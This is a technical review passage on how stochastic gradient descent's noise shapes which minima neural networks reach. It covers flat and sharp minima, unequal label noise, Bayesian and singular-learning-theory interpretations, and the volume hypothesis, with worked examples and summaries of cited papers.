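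Recent studies of linear networks are consistent with this. Diagonal linear networks are models in which each weight is a simple function of two parameters, as in the sparse regression task. *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* derives an SDE that follows SGD closely when there are many parameters, even if the steps are not small. The resulting equations predict the loss and the Hessian trace during training. For one such parameterisation, with no label noise and a small enough step size, the loss under the SDE converges to zero exponentially fast with high probability. In simulations with varying step sizes, the loss sometimes rises sharply while the trace drops, so some flattening takes place far from convergence.

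*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that multiply several weight matrices and learn the components of a target matrix one after another, strongest first. For a two-layer network without label noise, the noise variance along a component is proportional to (s − w)²w², where s is the component's true strength and w is the strength learned so far. The variance peaks when the network has learned half the component and is zero once w = s. SGD then ends with the same components as gradient flow. With label noise, w keeps fluctuating around a value close to s.

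Corlouer and colleagues conclude that gradient noise does not fundamentally change the course of learning. But their exact results assume that the layers stay balanced, and therefore do not test the drift towards flat minima. In the two-parameter example, balance means a² = b², so the imbalance is already zero. Their predictions also held qualitatively when they dropped this assumption, but those predictions describe what the network computes, not where it lies on the set of minima.

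*On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026) finds that when the layers are unbalanced, label noise makes the second layer oscillate. This oscillation moves the network from the "lazy" regime, in which its features barely change, to the "rich" regime, in which they adapt to the data. Extending the theory to nonlinear networks and classification remains an open problem.

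### Less reliance on spurious features

Smith and colleagues' variance penalty can affect generalisation without involving the Hessian. Suppose a network has to recognise dogs, and huskies are the only animals shown in snow in its training pictures. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) uses this example to explain why small batches might help. A batch without huskies does not reinforce the accidental link between snow and dogs, and if the learning rate is large enough, each such batch moves the parameters away from that link.

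A network with a single parameter might use a shortcut that works for 95 of 100 training examples and fails for the other 5. If its gradient is 0 on each of the 95 and 1 on each of the 5, the average gradient is 0.05 and the variance is 0.0475. A network with a gradient of 0.05 on every example has the same average but zero variance. GD's penalty is the same for both networks, but SGD's is larger for the one that uses the shortcut because SGD also penalises variance.

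Mirzaie, Alipanah and colleagues (2026) found an effect of this kind in *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning*. They prove that SGD suppresses dependence on spurious features in linear models, and report the same tendency in deep networks on several benchmarks. Full-batch GD did not have this benefit and sometimes made models rely on shortcuts even more. Earlier work, including *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025), had linked high learning rates to less reliance on spurious features. Mirzaie and colleagues show that small batches also reduce this reliance, and attribute both effects to SGD's implicit regularisation. *The Silent Helper* likewise reports that stronger implicit regularisation raises accuracy on the group of examples where a model does worst, by more than better overall generalisation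 would explain.

SGD does not always avoid shortcuts. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that SGD tends to favour the shortcut in a task where the correct rule depends on a combination of two inputs and is harder to learn. This may be compatible with the results in which SGD avoids shortcuts, since several of the paper's simulations used batches of 5,000 and a learning rate of 0.01, which would make the variance penalty very weak. The features a network learns first can also differ from those it finally relies on.

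## When does gradient noise lead to sharper minima?

SGD's modified loss penalises fluctuations of the gradient between batches. In the theorems about label noise, the minima with the smallest fluctuations are also the flattest. This is not always true when a network has several outputs and the labels are noisier for some than for others, which is why SGD can drift towards sharper minima in the model of Xu and colleagues.

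### Fluctuation and sharpness

Consider a network with several outputs, trained with squared error. Let ∇f be the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the outputs on one example. Suppose the network has learned the true relation between inputs and targets, so that its remaining error on an example is label noise ε, with mean zero and covariance Σ, independent of the input. Up to its sign, the gradient of that example's loss is ∇fᵀε. Its average squared length, the fluctuation, is

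S = E‖∇fᵀε‖² = Tr(ΣM), with M = E[∇f∇fᵀ]

Xu and colleagues measure sharpness by the Hessian trace, which here is

T = Tr(M)

Each diagonal entry of M measures how sensitive one output is to changes in the parameters. If the noise in different outputs is uncorrelated, T is the plain sum of these entries, while S weights each entry by the noise variance of its output. SGD can therefore lower S by making the noisy outputs less sensitive, even if the other outputs become much more sensitive. In general,

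λmin(Σ) · T ≤ S ≤ λmax(Σ) · T

where λmin and λmax are the smallest and largest eigenvalues. With uncorrelated noise of equal variance σ² in every output, S = σ²T, and the flattest minimum also has the smallest fluctuation. With variances of 1 and 100, the two bounds differ by a factor of 100, so a low S does not guarantee a low T.

Xu and colleagues mistakenly print this inequality with S and T exchanged. If Σ = 4I, where I is the identity matrix, then S = 4T, but the printed version would require T = 4S. The formulas in their proof lead to the inequality above, so the error does not affect their main result.

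### Why earlier theorems could not show the effect

The label-noise theorems of Blanc and colleagues, Damian and colleagues and Li and colleagues cover networks with one output, where Σ is a single number σ² and S is therefore always proportional to T. Li and colleagues use only one property of label noise, which is that the noise covariance matches the Hessian on the set of minima. With several outputs, the noise covariance is E[∇fᵀΣ∇f] and the Hessian is E[∇fᵀ∇f]. These are proportional if the noise has equal variance and is uncorrelated across outputs, but generally not otherwise.

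Even a model with a single output could show the effect if some examples had noisier labels than others, because S would give more weight to the gradients of those examples. The earlier theorems exclude this case too, since they assume the same noise level for all examples.

### The exact result for linear networks

Xu and colleagues solve the problem for deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in turn. They assume that the targets come from a linear map plus label noise, and that the layers are wide enough to represent that map. They prove that, as the learning rate η tends to zero, all global minima of the modified loss have the same Hessian eigenvalues, which depend only on the inputs, the target map, the label noise and the number of layers. The starting point therefore has no effect on the final sharpness.

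The smallest interesting case has two layers, two independent inputs of variance 1, and two outputs that should each copy one input. Let the label noise have variance 1 in the quiet output and 100 in the noisy one. Up to a rotation of the hidden units, the selected network has one hidden unit per output. Unit k receives its input with weight wₖ and passes it on with weight uₖ = 1/wₖ, and the weights between different pairs are zero. For such networks,

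T = Σₖ (2wₖ² + 2uₖ²)

S = Σₖ (101wₖ² + 2σₖ²uₖ²)

where σₖ² is the noise variance of output k. Setting the derivative of S to zero gives wₖ⁴ = 2σₖ²/101.

| Minimum | Weights (w, u) for the quiet output | Weights (w, u) for the noisy output | Sharpness T | Fluctuation S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattest | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 8 | 404 |
| Selected by SGD | (0.38, 2.67) | (1.19, 0.84) | 18.7 | 313 |

The 101 is the sum of the two noise variances, which both appear because every hidden unit has a trainable connection to both outputs, even where the current weight is zero. The gradient for such a connection is the output's error times the hidden unit's activity, so errors in the noisy output add noise to the gradient of its connection from the quiet output's unit. Shrinking w for that unit lowers its activity and therefore this noise. u then has to grow to keep the quiet output correct, which makes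 the network sharper but adds little gradient noise because the quiet output's errors are small.

With equal variances, the formula gives w = u = 1 for both units, and SGD selects the flattest minimum, with T = 8. With variances of 1 and 10,000, T rises to about 146, and it grows without limit as the ratio of the variances increases. The largest eigenvalue behaves similarly, rising from 2 at the flattest minimum to 8.5 at the one selected with variances of 1 and 100.

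Depth makes little difference to how sharp the selected minimum is relative to the flattest one. With noise variances of 1 and 100, the selected minimum is 2.3 times as sharp for two layers and 2.6 times as sharp for three. The ratio approaches 3.0 as the number of layers grows.

### Does SGD really minimise this objective?

Xu and colleagues assume that SGD minimises the modified loss and then find that loss's minima, rather than solving the training dynamics. For linear networks, however, a direct calculation gives the same result.

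A hidden unit's imbalance is the sum of its squared incoming weights minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights. One SGD step changes this imbalance by η²(‖g_in‖² − ‖g_out‖²), where g_in and g_out are the gradients with respect to the incoming and outgoing weights. The terms proportional to η cancel because multiplying one set of weights and dividing the other by the same positive factor leaves the loss unchanged. This generalises the shrinking imbalance a² − b² in the two-parameter example.

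At the flattest minimum in the table, with one example per batch, the average change for the quiet output's unit is η²(2 − 101) = −99η². SGD therefore starts to shrink the weight entering this unit relative to the weight leaving it, which moves it away from the flattest minimum. The drift stops at the minimum where 2σₖ²uₖ² = 101wₖ², which is the one the modified loss selects.

In *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024) derive this balance condition from the continuous-time equation for SGD. They prove that each family of parameter settings made equivalent by a rescaling symmetry generally has one balance point, possibly at infinity, and that noise pushes SGD towards it. In their experiments on two-layer linear networks, SGD ended near the predicted minimum, while GD from the same starting point ended more than an order of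 magnitude away. Depending on the data, SGD's solution was sharper or flatter than a network with balanced layers.

### Experiments with unequal noise

Xu and colleagues trained several kinds of network with equal and unequal label noise. The table gives the standard deviations of the noise.

| Network and data | Unequal noise | Equal noise |
|---|---|---|
| Three-layer linear network, two outputs | 10 and 0.1 | 10 and 10 |
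| Two-layer ReLU network, artificial data | 3 and 0.03 | 3 and 3 |
| Two-layer ReLU network, MNIST | 10 for five classes, 1 for the other five | 10 for all classes |
| Small transformer, artificial data | 4 for one output, 0.04 for the others | 4 for all outputs |

In the linear network, equal noise led to the lowest possible sharpness, as predicted. With unequal noise, sharpness rose in all four cases. Xu and colleagues also varied the ratio of the largest noise variance to the smallest, and added recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. Sharpness relative to training with equal noise increased with this ratio under both squared error and cross-entropy. It levelled off at high ratios, which they attribute to runs too short to reach the sharpest minima.

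In their most informative test, described earlier, they switched from SGD to full-batch GD while training the linear network with unequal noise. Sharpness stopped rising after the switch, so gradient noise was causing the rise. This differs from progressive sharpening, which also occurs under GD.

The evidence from nonlinear networks is weaker, because the unequal condition also had less noise in total. In the transformer, for example, its total noise variance was about an eighth of that in the equal condition. In the linear theory, the total doesn't affect which minimum is selected, but weaker noise slows any drift towards flat minima, so it could account for part of the difference. Comparing equal and unequal noise with the same total variance would separate the two explanations.

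A further problem with the MNIST experiment is that the two conditions differed in their average labels as well as in their noise. Xu and colleagues added the noise to the labels and then applied a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into probabilities, so the five classes with strong noise took most of the label probability.

### Unequal uncertainty in ordinary data

Xu and colleagues suggest that unequal noise might explain sharpening in transformers that predict text, because words such as "the" are often easy to predict while nouns and verbs are harder. They also mention data sets in which some classes are much more common than others.

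This suggestion runs into a problem with cross-entropy, the usual loss for such tasks. If the network's probabilities match the true ones, the covariance of the examples' gradients equals the Hessian, by the classical identity behind the H/B rule for SGD's noise. S and T are then equal, however much the uncertainty varies between words or classes. Such variation would separate fluctuation from sharpness only if the network's probabilities were wrong. The result for squared error therefore does not carry over directly to language models.

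The theory also predicts no preference between flat and sharp minima if a network fits every label exactly, because S is then zero at every minimum.

### Larger learning rates

The exact result holds as η tends to zero. At a finite learning rate, stability limits how sharp the selected minimum can be. In the two-layer case with noise variances of 1 and 10,000, the selected minimum has a largest eigenvalue of about 72. With η = 0.05, GD's limit is 40, and SGD's limit is no higher under the averaged stability criterion, so SGD could not settle at that minimum.

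Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, tested this interaction on two-layer linear networks with two outputs. Their theory predicted which combinations of learning rate and noise imbalance would bring training to the stability limit, but it did not explain the whole path there. In one run, sharpness and the fluctuation first both fell, then sharpness rose while the fluctuation kept falling, and finally both rose. A preference for small fluctuations cannot explain the final phase, which Ziyin and colleagues attribute to effects of higher order in η.

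At the edge of stability, gradient noise can instead lower sharpness, as Liao and colleagues describe. Their theory applies to a different regime from that of Xu and colleagues, and nobody has worked out which effect dominates in a large network with unequal noise and an ordinary learning rate. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that very large learning rates might suppress the sharpening.

### Earlier constructed cases

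*SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2021) had already constructed losses on which SGD behaves badly. The simplest is ½xw², where w is the only parameter and x is 1 or −2 with equal probability at each step. The average loss is −¼w², so w = 0 is a maximum. With a learning rate of 1, a step with x = 1 sends w to exactly zero, where it stays, and a step with x = −2 triples w. The average of w grows by 50% per step, but the chance that w is still nonzero after t steps is only 2⁻ᵗ, so SGD converges to the maximum.

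The effect also occurs when no step lands exactly on zero. With η = 0.8, the two kinds of step multiply w by 0.2 and 2.6, so one of each shrinks it by almost half. In a simulation with this η, 2,000 runs gathered at the maximum. If η is below 0.5, SGD escapes the maximum, as expected.

Another loss that Ziyin and colleagues study has two parameters and four minima, two of them sharper than the others. Its noise acts only on the first parameter, w₁, with a strength proportional to w₁. The noise vanishes at the sharper minima, where w₁ is zero, but persists at the flatter ones. They prove that, for any learning rate below a certain constant, some noise strength makes the sharper minima the only ones to which SGD can converge. As in the linear networks, SGD settles where the gradient fluctuates least.

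However, this construction is weak evidence that SGD favours sharper minima over equally good flatter ones, because its sharper minima also have lower loss. For one choice of constants, the Hessian trace is 18 at the sharper minima and 6 at the flatter ones, and the average loss is −1 at the sharper minima and −0.25 at the flatter ones. The construction also allows the noise strength to be chosen after the learning rate.

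Their third case, which is closer to a neural network, has a single hidden neuron that squares its input and one training input whose label is −1 or 2 with equal probability. With η = 0.001, training reached the minima, where the loss is 2.25. With η = 0.1, all 1,000 runs ended at a point where both weights are zero and the loss is 2.5. This point is a saddle with a zero Hessian, so the case shows that SGD can settle at a higher loss where there is less gradient noise, but not that it favours sharpness. Ziyin and colleagues describe their constructions as "minimal and simplistic toy examples that are far from practice".

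## Does SGD behave like Bayesian inference?

In the constructed cases, SGD concentrates where the gradient fluctuates least, even if that is a maximum of the loss. Bayesian inference would not do this, because it favours parameter settings that explain the data well. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every parameter setting before any data arrive. It then multiplies this by the probability that the setting gives to the training labels, and normalises the product to get the posterior.

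Researchers have linked SGD to the Bayesian posterior in two ways. Some argue that gradient noise makes SGD move through parameter space much as a posterior sampler would. Others defend the volume hypothesis, which holds that minima that generalise well take up far more of parameter space than other minima, so almost any procedure that fits the data will find one, even without gradient noise.

### The evidence for a minimum

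With cross-entropy, nL(θ) is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to all n training labels. The Bayesian evidence averages this probability over the prior density p(θ):

evidence = ∫ exp(−nL(θ)) p(θ) dθ

Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, use the evidence to compare minima. Suppose the prior is Gaussian, centred at zero, with variance 1/α in every direction. If the loss near a minimum θ₀ is quadratic with curvatures λᵢ, the region around θ₀ contributes about

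exp(−nL(θ₀) − ½α‖θ₀‖²) · ∏ᵢ √(α/(nλᵢ + α))

The product on the right is the Occam factor. It is roughly the fraction of the prior's range that fits the data about as well as θ₀ does, so it is larger for flatter minima.

If two minima have the same loss but one has a tenth of the other's curvature in ten directions, each of those directions contributes a factor of about √10, so the evidence for the flatter minimum is about 10⁵ times as high. The sharper minimum has the higher evidence if its total loss is lower by more than ln 10⁵, or about 11.5, which is only 0.0115 per example with 1,000 examples.

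Smith and Le present the Bayesian evidence as an answer to the rescaling objection of Dinh and colleagues, because the integral does not depend on the choice of coordinates. But this holds only if the prior changes along with the coordinates. Under a fixed prior, two parameter settings that compute the same function can still differ in evidence. In the two-parameter example with α = 1, the prior density at (1, 1) is about 10²¹ times that at (10, 0.1). This affects the evidence far more than the width of the low-loss strip, which is seven times as wide at (1, 1) as at (10, 0.1).

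Smith and Le tested whether the evidence tracks generalisation by computing it for a linear classifier trained on 800 MNIST images of zeros and ones. The classifier could fit either the true labels or random ones. With random labels, its evidence was always lower than that of a model that guesses. With true labels, its evidence was higher than the guessing model's for a suitable penalty on the weights, and it peaked at the penalty that gave the lowest test cross-entropy. The evidence therefore distinguished learning from memorising without test data. However, a linear classifier has only one minimum, so the experiment does not compare flat and sharp minima of the same loss.

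### An optimal batch size

One version of SGD, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), does sample the posterior. It takes small steps and adds Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction, at a fixed temperature. After enough steps, the probability that the parameters are in a given basin equals that basin's share of the evidence. The continuous version of this process is Langevin dynamics.

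Smith and Le proposed that the noise of small batches has a similar effect, although the noise is stronger in some directions than in others. The gradient moves the parameters towards low loss while the noise tends to keep them in broad minima, so test accuracy should peak at an intermediate noise level. Smith and Le trained a network with 800 hidden units on 1,000 MNIST images, with a learning rate of 1 and momentum of 0.9. After 10,000 steps, test accuracy was highest at an intermediate batch size. Training failed with batches smaller than about 10.

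The best batch size B should be proportional to ηn, where η is the learning rate and n is the size of the training set. In terms of the average loss L, the posterior exp(−nL) has a temperature of 1/n, while SGD's temperature is proportional to η/B, so their ratio stays fixed if B grows in proportion to ηn. In Smith and Le's experiments, the best batch size was proportional to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude, and to the size of the training set above about 20,000 examples. It also grew as 1/(1 − m) when they varied the momentum m, as they had predicted.

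In the main comparison, every batch size had the same number of updates, so the lower accuracy of large batches was not due to shorter training. The experiment is therefore good evidence for an optimal noise level on this task. It is weaker evidence for the Bayesian explanation, because any theory in which some noise helps and too much prevents learning would predict a peak in accuracy. Smith and Le did not measure the curvature or the Bayesian evidence of the networks they trained. They also trained without a penalty on the weights, which corresponds to a prior of infinite width, and the Bayesian evidence is not well defined under such a prior. When they added a penalty, the accuracy gap between small and full batches shrank considerably, so an explicit prior can replace much of the noise's benefit.

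### The shape of SGD's fluctuations

A stricter test is whether SGD's random movement around a minimum has the same shape as the posterior. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, calculated this for a quadratic loss with constant Gaussian noise and small steps. The covariance Σ of SGD's position settles at the solution of

ΣH + HΣ = (η/B) K

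where K is the covariance of the individual examples' gradients. The posterior has covariance H⁻¹/n, if the prior is weak enough to ignore. It is therefore wide in flat directions and narrow in steep ones.

Noise of equal strength in every direction would give SGD the right shape, because Σ would then be proportional to H⁻¹. But under the H/B rule, where K equals H, the solution is the equal spread that Jastrzębski and colleagues derived, with variance η/(2B) in every curved direction. With n = 50,000, η = 0.01 and B = 100, two directions of different curvature compare as follows:

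| Curvature | Posterior variance | SGD variance | SGD compared with the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.000002 | 0.00005 | 25 times too large |
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.00005 | 4 times too small |

No learning rate or batch size makes SGD's variance match the posterior's in both directions. Mandt and colleagues derive the learning rate that brings SGD closest to the posterior, by a standard measure of the distance between distributions. In this example, that rate gives a variance of about 0.000004 in both directions, which is twice the posterior's variance in the steep direction and one-fiftieth of it in the flat one.

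Ordinary SGD is therefore not a posterior sampler, even around a single minimum. Mandt and colleagues aimed instead to turn SGD into an approximate sampler that needs little computation, for use with statistical models. They prove that, under their assumptions, multiplying each gradient by a suitable multiple of the inverse of K makes the match exact. Their formula for Σ agreed closely with measurements on linear regression. But they assume that the loss curves upwards in every direction, which is not true of networks with connected sets of minima.

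The mismatch also affects the choice between minima. If the exponential escape formula of Xie and colleagues held, SGD would favour flat minima more strongly than Bayesian inference does.

### Sampling from a different loss

Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, ask what SGD samples from, if not the posterior. They assume that the distribution of SGD's parameters eventually settles to some density ρ, and define a potential Φ by

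ρ ∝ exp(−2BΦ/η)

SGD then behaves as if it minimises the average of Φ, minus η/(2B) times the entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is. Fitting a distribution by this trade-off is called variational inference. Chaudhari and Soatto prove that Φ equals the training loss only if the noise is equally strong in every direction.

This is far from true in practice. In the networks they measured, the rank of the noise covariance was between 0.3% and 2% of the number of parameters, so almost all directions had next to no noise. Under the H/B rule, the potential around a minimum with loss ½xᵀHx is ½‖x‖². This is a round bowl whose width doesn't depend on the curvature of the loss, so it doesn't reflect how sharp the minimum was.

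The variational result is weaker than it sounds, because any random process of this type that settles to a fixed density minimises an average potential minus an entropy, once the potential is defined from that density. The result is informative only if we know the potential Φ, which nobody can compute for a deep network.

Chaudhari and Soatto also argue that unequal noise makes SGD circulate in closed loops instead of jittering around a minimum. They trained a small network on shrunken MNIST images for 100,000 epochs and found slow periodic components in the weights' movement and correlations between weights at distant times. The full gradient remained large throughout. These observations rule out simple jitter around a point, but they could occur without loops. With η = 0.001, SGD's position along a direction with curvature 0.001 stays correlated for about a million steps, even without circulation.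 Unequal noise also doesn't always produce loops. In the H/B case, the pull of the gradient and the spread of the noise balance in every direction, and there is no circulation.

### Minima with zero curvature

The quadratic approximation to the evidence breaks down on connected sets of minima, where the determinant of H is zero. A prior, which contributes the α in the Occam factor, keeps the result finite, but the formula then treats the loss as constant at any distance along each flat direction. The set of minima may instead bend or cross itself, or the loss may grow as the fourth power of distance along some directions.

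Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, replaces the determinant by a measure of how fast the low-loss region shrinks. Let V(ε) be the volume of settings near a minimum whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. For small ε, and apart from possible logarithmic factors,

V(ε) ∝ ε^Λ

The exponent Λ is the local learning coefficient. A minimum that lies on a smooth set of minima and has k curved directions has Λ = k/2. The one-parameter loss w² therefore has Λ = 1/2, while w⁴ has Λ = 1/4. A lower Λ means more nearby parameter settings fit almost as well.

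With a large number n of training examples, the evidence is roughly exp(−nL) · n^(−Λ). Lowering Λ by 1 therefore multiplies the evidence by n. If n is 50,000, that is a factor of 50,000, whereas making one nonzero curvature ten times smaller multiplies the evidence by only √10. So in large samples, the number of curved directions matters more than how strongly each one curves.

The learning coefficient cannot replace sharpness in explaining a drift from sharper to flatter points along a smooth set of minima with a constant number of curved directions, because it has the same value at every point. In the two-parameter example, there is one curved direction everywhere on the curve ab = 1, so Λ is 1/2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), though the second point is sharper.

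### Does SGD seek out singular minima?

A low learning coefficient raises the posterior probability of a region, but SGD still has to reach it. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) model late training as diffusion through a porous material, where dead ends and narrow passages slow a particle. An ordinary random walk covers a distance proportional to the square root of time. In their model, the exponent of time is d/(2Λ) instead of 1/2, where the "spectral dimension" d describes how much of the low-loss region SGD can reach. They conclude that SGD settles into a distorted version of the posterior that gives more weight to regions that are easier to reach.

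Hennick and De Baerdemacker measured how far the weights of several networks moved late in training. In a language model with a million parameters, the distance grew as time to the power 0.33, so it roughly doubled when the time grew tenfold. For ResNet18 the exponent was 0.004, so the weights had practically stopped. Simple power laws fitted these curves very well. The researchers estimated d from the same curves, using the relation that the theory assumes, so the good fit is evidence for a power law but not for the role the theory gives Λ.

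They also trained many copies of a small network with SGD to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points, and compared the solutions with an approximate posterior sampled using SGLD. SGD ended in one cluster of solutions more often than SGLD did. After the theory's correction for reachability, the two distributions almost coincided, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009, where 0 means identical. However, they chose a length scale in the correction by comparing the theory with the observed distribution of SGD's solutions. The theory also replaces the direction-dependent noise with a single number, so it leaves out the mismatch that Mandt and colleagues found.

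Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, gives a more rigorous reason to expect that noise of equal strength in every direction pulls the parameters towards singular minima. If the two-parameter network has a target of 0 instead of 1, the loss is ½a²b², and its minima are the two axes, which cross at the origin. The sharpness at the minimum (a, 0) is a². For a very small learning rate, Larsson calculates that the parameters drift along the axis towards the origin at a speed proportional to 1/a. This speed grows without limit as they approach the origin, and once they reach it they stay there.

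The loss a⁴b² has the same two axes as minima, but now Λ is 1/4 on the line a = 0 and 1/2 on the rest of the line b = 0. Parameters that start on the line b = 0 drift to the crossing and switch to the line a = 0. They keep moving along that line but do not switch back. In general, Larsson divides the minima into layers by learning coefficient and derives a candidate motion that passes from one layer to the next more singular one.

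The result applies more directly to SGLD than to ordinary SGD, which would not move along these axes because it has no noise there. Larsson does not prove that the actual process converges to the candidate motion, and leaves open the case in which the noise follows the Hessian. The proof also requires a very smooth loss, which excludes ReLU networks.

### Volume without noise

The volume hypothesis avoids these problems with the noise because it concerns where minima lie, not how SGD fluctuates around them. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, distinguish two forms of it. They think the strong form, that training samples from the posterior, is probably false for real networks. In the weaker form, the probability that training reaches a basin is proportional to the basin's share of the prior, regardless of what training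 does inside the basin.

Gradient descent on a quadratic loss shows why the strong form fails. If the parameters start out random, with variance 1 in two directions whose curvatures are 1 and 0.1, then after five units of training time the variance along the flatter direction is about 8,000 times that along the steeper one. Under the posterior, the ratio would be about 10. But every starting point leads to the same basin, so the weaker form is unaffected.

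Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, first showed that there are many bad minima. They "poisoned" the training objective by adding a term that rewards wrong answers on extra examples. On SVHN, a set of pictures of house numbers, a ResNet-18 trained this way classified all the training pictures correctly but only 28.2% of the test pictures. Normal training from the same initial weights reached 97.1% on the test pictures. On a simpler task, classifying points on two spirals, they found bad minima close to every stage of SGD's path.

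Huang and colleagues then estimated the volume of the basins. They moved away from a minimum in 3,000 random directions and recorded the distance r at which the loss exceeded 0.1. In p dimensions, the volume is proportional to the average of rᵖ. On SVHN, the basins of good minima were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those of bad ones. With 270,000 parameters, a basin needs to be only 9% wider in every direction for its volume to be 10,000 orders of magnitude larger.

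If volume explains generalisation, the choice of optimiser should matter little. Huang and colleagues trained a VGG13 network on CIFAR-10 with 13 methods, including two that do not follow gradients. With every method, the network generalised far better than a linear model they trained with SGD. The linear model fitted every training image but reached only 49% test accuracy, while a ResNet-18 of comparable size, also trained with SGD, reached 92%. The architecture must therefore account for most of this difference.

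The comparison of volumes is less conclusive. It shows that the bad minima found by poisoning are small, but the chance of landing in a bad minimum also depends on how many there are. The low-loss region around a minimum also differs from the set of starting points from which training reaches it.

### Guessing until the data fit

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, tested training methods that don't use gradients. Their "guess-and-check" method draws random parameters until a network classifies every training example correctly. This method follows no path and has no learning rate, so the probability of finding a type of solution depends only on its volume in parameter space. Another method, pattern search, tries out changes to the parameters. With very few training examples, these methods reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's.

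This is the most direct evidence that generalisation does not require SGD's implicit regularisation. It is limited to tiny problems because guessing takes so many attempts. If a random network had an independent even chance on each of 16 two-class examples, a perfect fit would take about 65,000 guesses, and with 32 examples it would take about 4 billion. Experiments at this scale can show that volume accounts for much of the ability to generalise, but not whether it also accounts for the accuracy differences of a few percentage points between small and large batches on full data sets.

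Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, made the comparison for larger problems by looking at individual functions. They defined a network's function as the list of labels it gives to a fixed set of test examples. For 100 examples in two classes, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible lists. They trained between 10,000 and a million networks from different random weights, stopping each when it had fitted the training set, and counted how often each function appeared. They then estimated how often the same functions would appear if they drew weights at random and kept only the networks that fit the training set.

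The second calculation would be impossible by brute force, so Mingard and colleagues used a Gaussian process, a statistical model of the outputs of infinitely wide random networks. The two sets of probabilities agreed closely for several architectures and for data sets of images, film reviews and radar signals. They also agreed when Adam or other variants replaced SGD. The probabilities of functions that fit the training data ranged over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and the most probable functions had low test error.

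Mingard and colleagues conclude that the bias towards good functions comes mainly from the architecture, and that SGD adds second-order effects. For example, batch size affected the function probabilities under Adam, but a change in learning rate could offset this. The batch-size results of Keskar and colleagues are compatible with this conclusion, but as a correction to the much larger effect of the architecture.

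The match with Bayesian sampling is not evidence that gradient noise does the sampling. Each run started from new random weights, and that alone could make the outcomes vary as widely as the posterior does. Most runs also stopped as soon as the network had fitted the training labels, which left no time for a slow drift along the set of minima. The comparison counts all weight settings that predict the same test labels as one function, so it cannot detect whether SGD favours the flatter of two settings that compute the same function. The agreement may be closer for the wide networks that Mingard and colleagues used than for other networks.

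### Better estimates of volume

Measuring distances in random directions usually underestimates a basin's volume by an enormous factor. Consider an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions with a radius of 1 along half of its axes and 100 along the other half. A ball of the same volume has a radius of 10. But almost every random direction has a component along the narrow axes, so the measured distance is typically 1.4, and the estimated volume is about 850 orders of magnitude too small. The method is correct on average only because of extremely rare directions that no feasible sample includes.

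Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling flatter directions more often and correcting for this. They use information Adam already stores about the size of each parameter's gradients. They also measure a different region, in which the network's predictions stay close to those of the trained network, and weight it by the distribution used to initialise the parameters. This gives an estimate of the probability that random initialisation would produce a network that behaves like the trained one. For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, the estimate was 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million, or a factor of almost 10¹² per parameter.

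With the improved method, a poisoned image network on CIFAR-10 again had a smaller volume than a normal one, but only late in training. For most of the first 30,000 steps the poisoned network had the larger volume, because it had learned less. Volume therefore shrinks as a network learns anything, useful or not, so it is a sensible guide to generalisation only when comparing networks that fit the training data about equally well. Scherlis and Belrose describe their results as broadly consistent with the volume hypothesis but do not regard any version of it as confirmed. They suggest measuring the set of initial weights that lead to a given behaviour, which would correspond much more closely to what training does.

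### Sharp minima that training rarely reaches

The volume hypothesis explains why training finds large basins, but the largest basins need not contain the best networks. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* tested whether they do by training networks on data sets of different sizes and measuring how large each network's basin was in the loss on the smallest set. This comparison is possible because a network that fits 60,000 MNIST images also fits any 60 of them, so it is also a minimum of the 60-image loss.

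On that loss, the networks trained on 60,000 images had much smaller basins than those trained on the 60 images alone, but they were far more accurate on test images (97.7% against 67.5% for one architecture). CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern. Training on the small set never produced a network nearly as accurate as the better ones, as one would expect if training finds minima in proportion to their volume.

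Adding data makes the better minima reachable by shrinking the others. For the MNIST network, the largest distance from the minimum to the edge of its basin fell by about a third for each tenfold increase in data, when each network was measured on its own training data. Minima from small data sets disappeared quickly as new examples raised their loss, so a minimum that was small on the old loss could become the largest one remaining.

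These results contradict the claim that the flattest minimum of a given loss generalises best, but they are consistent with Bayesian inference, which would also give the better network a low probability after only 60 images. That network contains information from 59,940 other images, and the small data set does not distinguish it from the many alternatives. A better optimiser would be unlikely to find it without an additional assumption about the task.

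The pattern was less clear on two other tasks, one using points on spirals and the other modular arithmetic. Training on larger data sets sometimes ended in basins smaller than those of other available minima. The paper suggests that these small basins may be numerous enough to have a large total volume. The differences were no larger than those between random seeds, so they are weak evidence either way.

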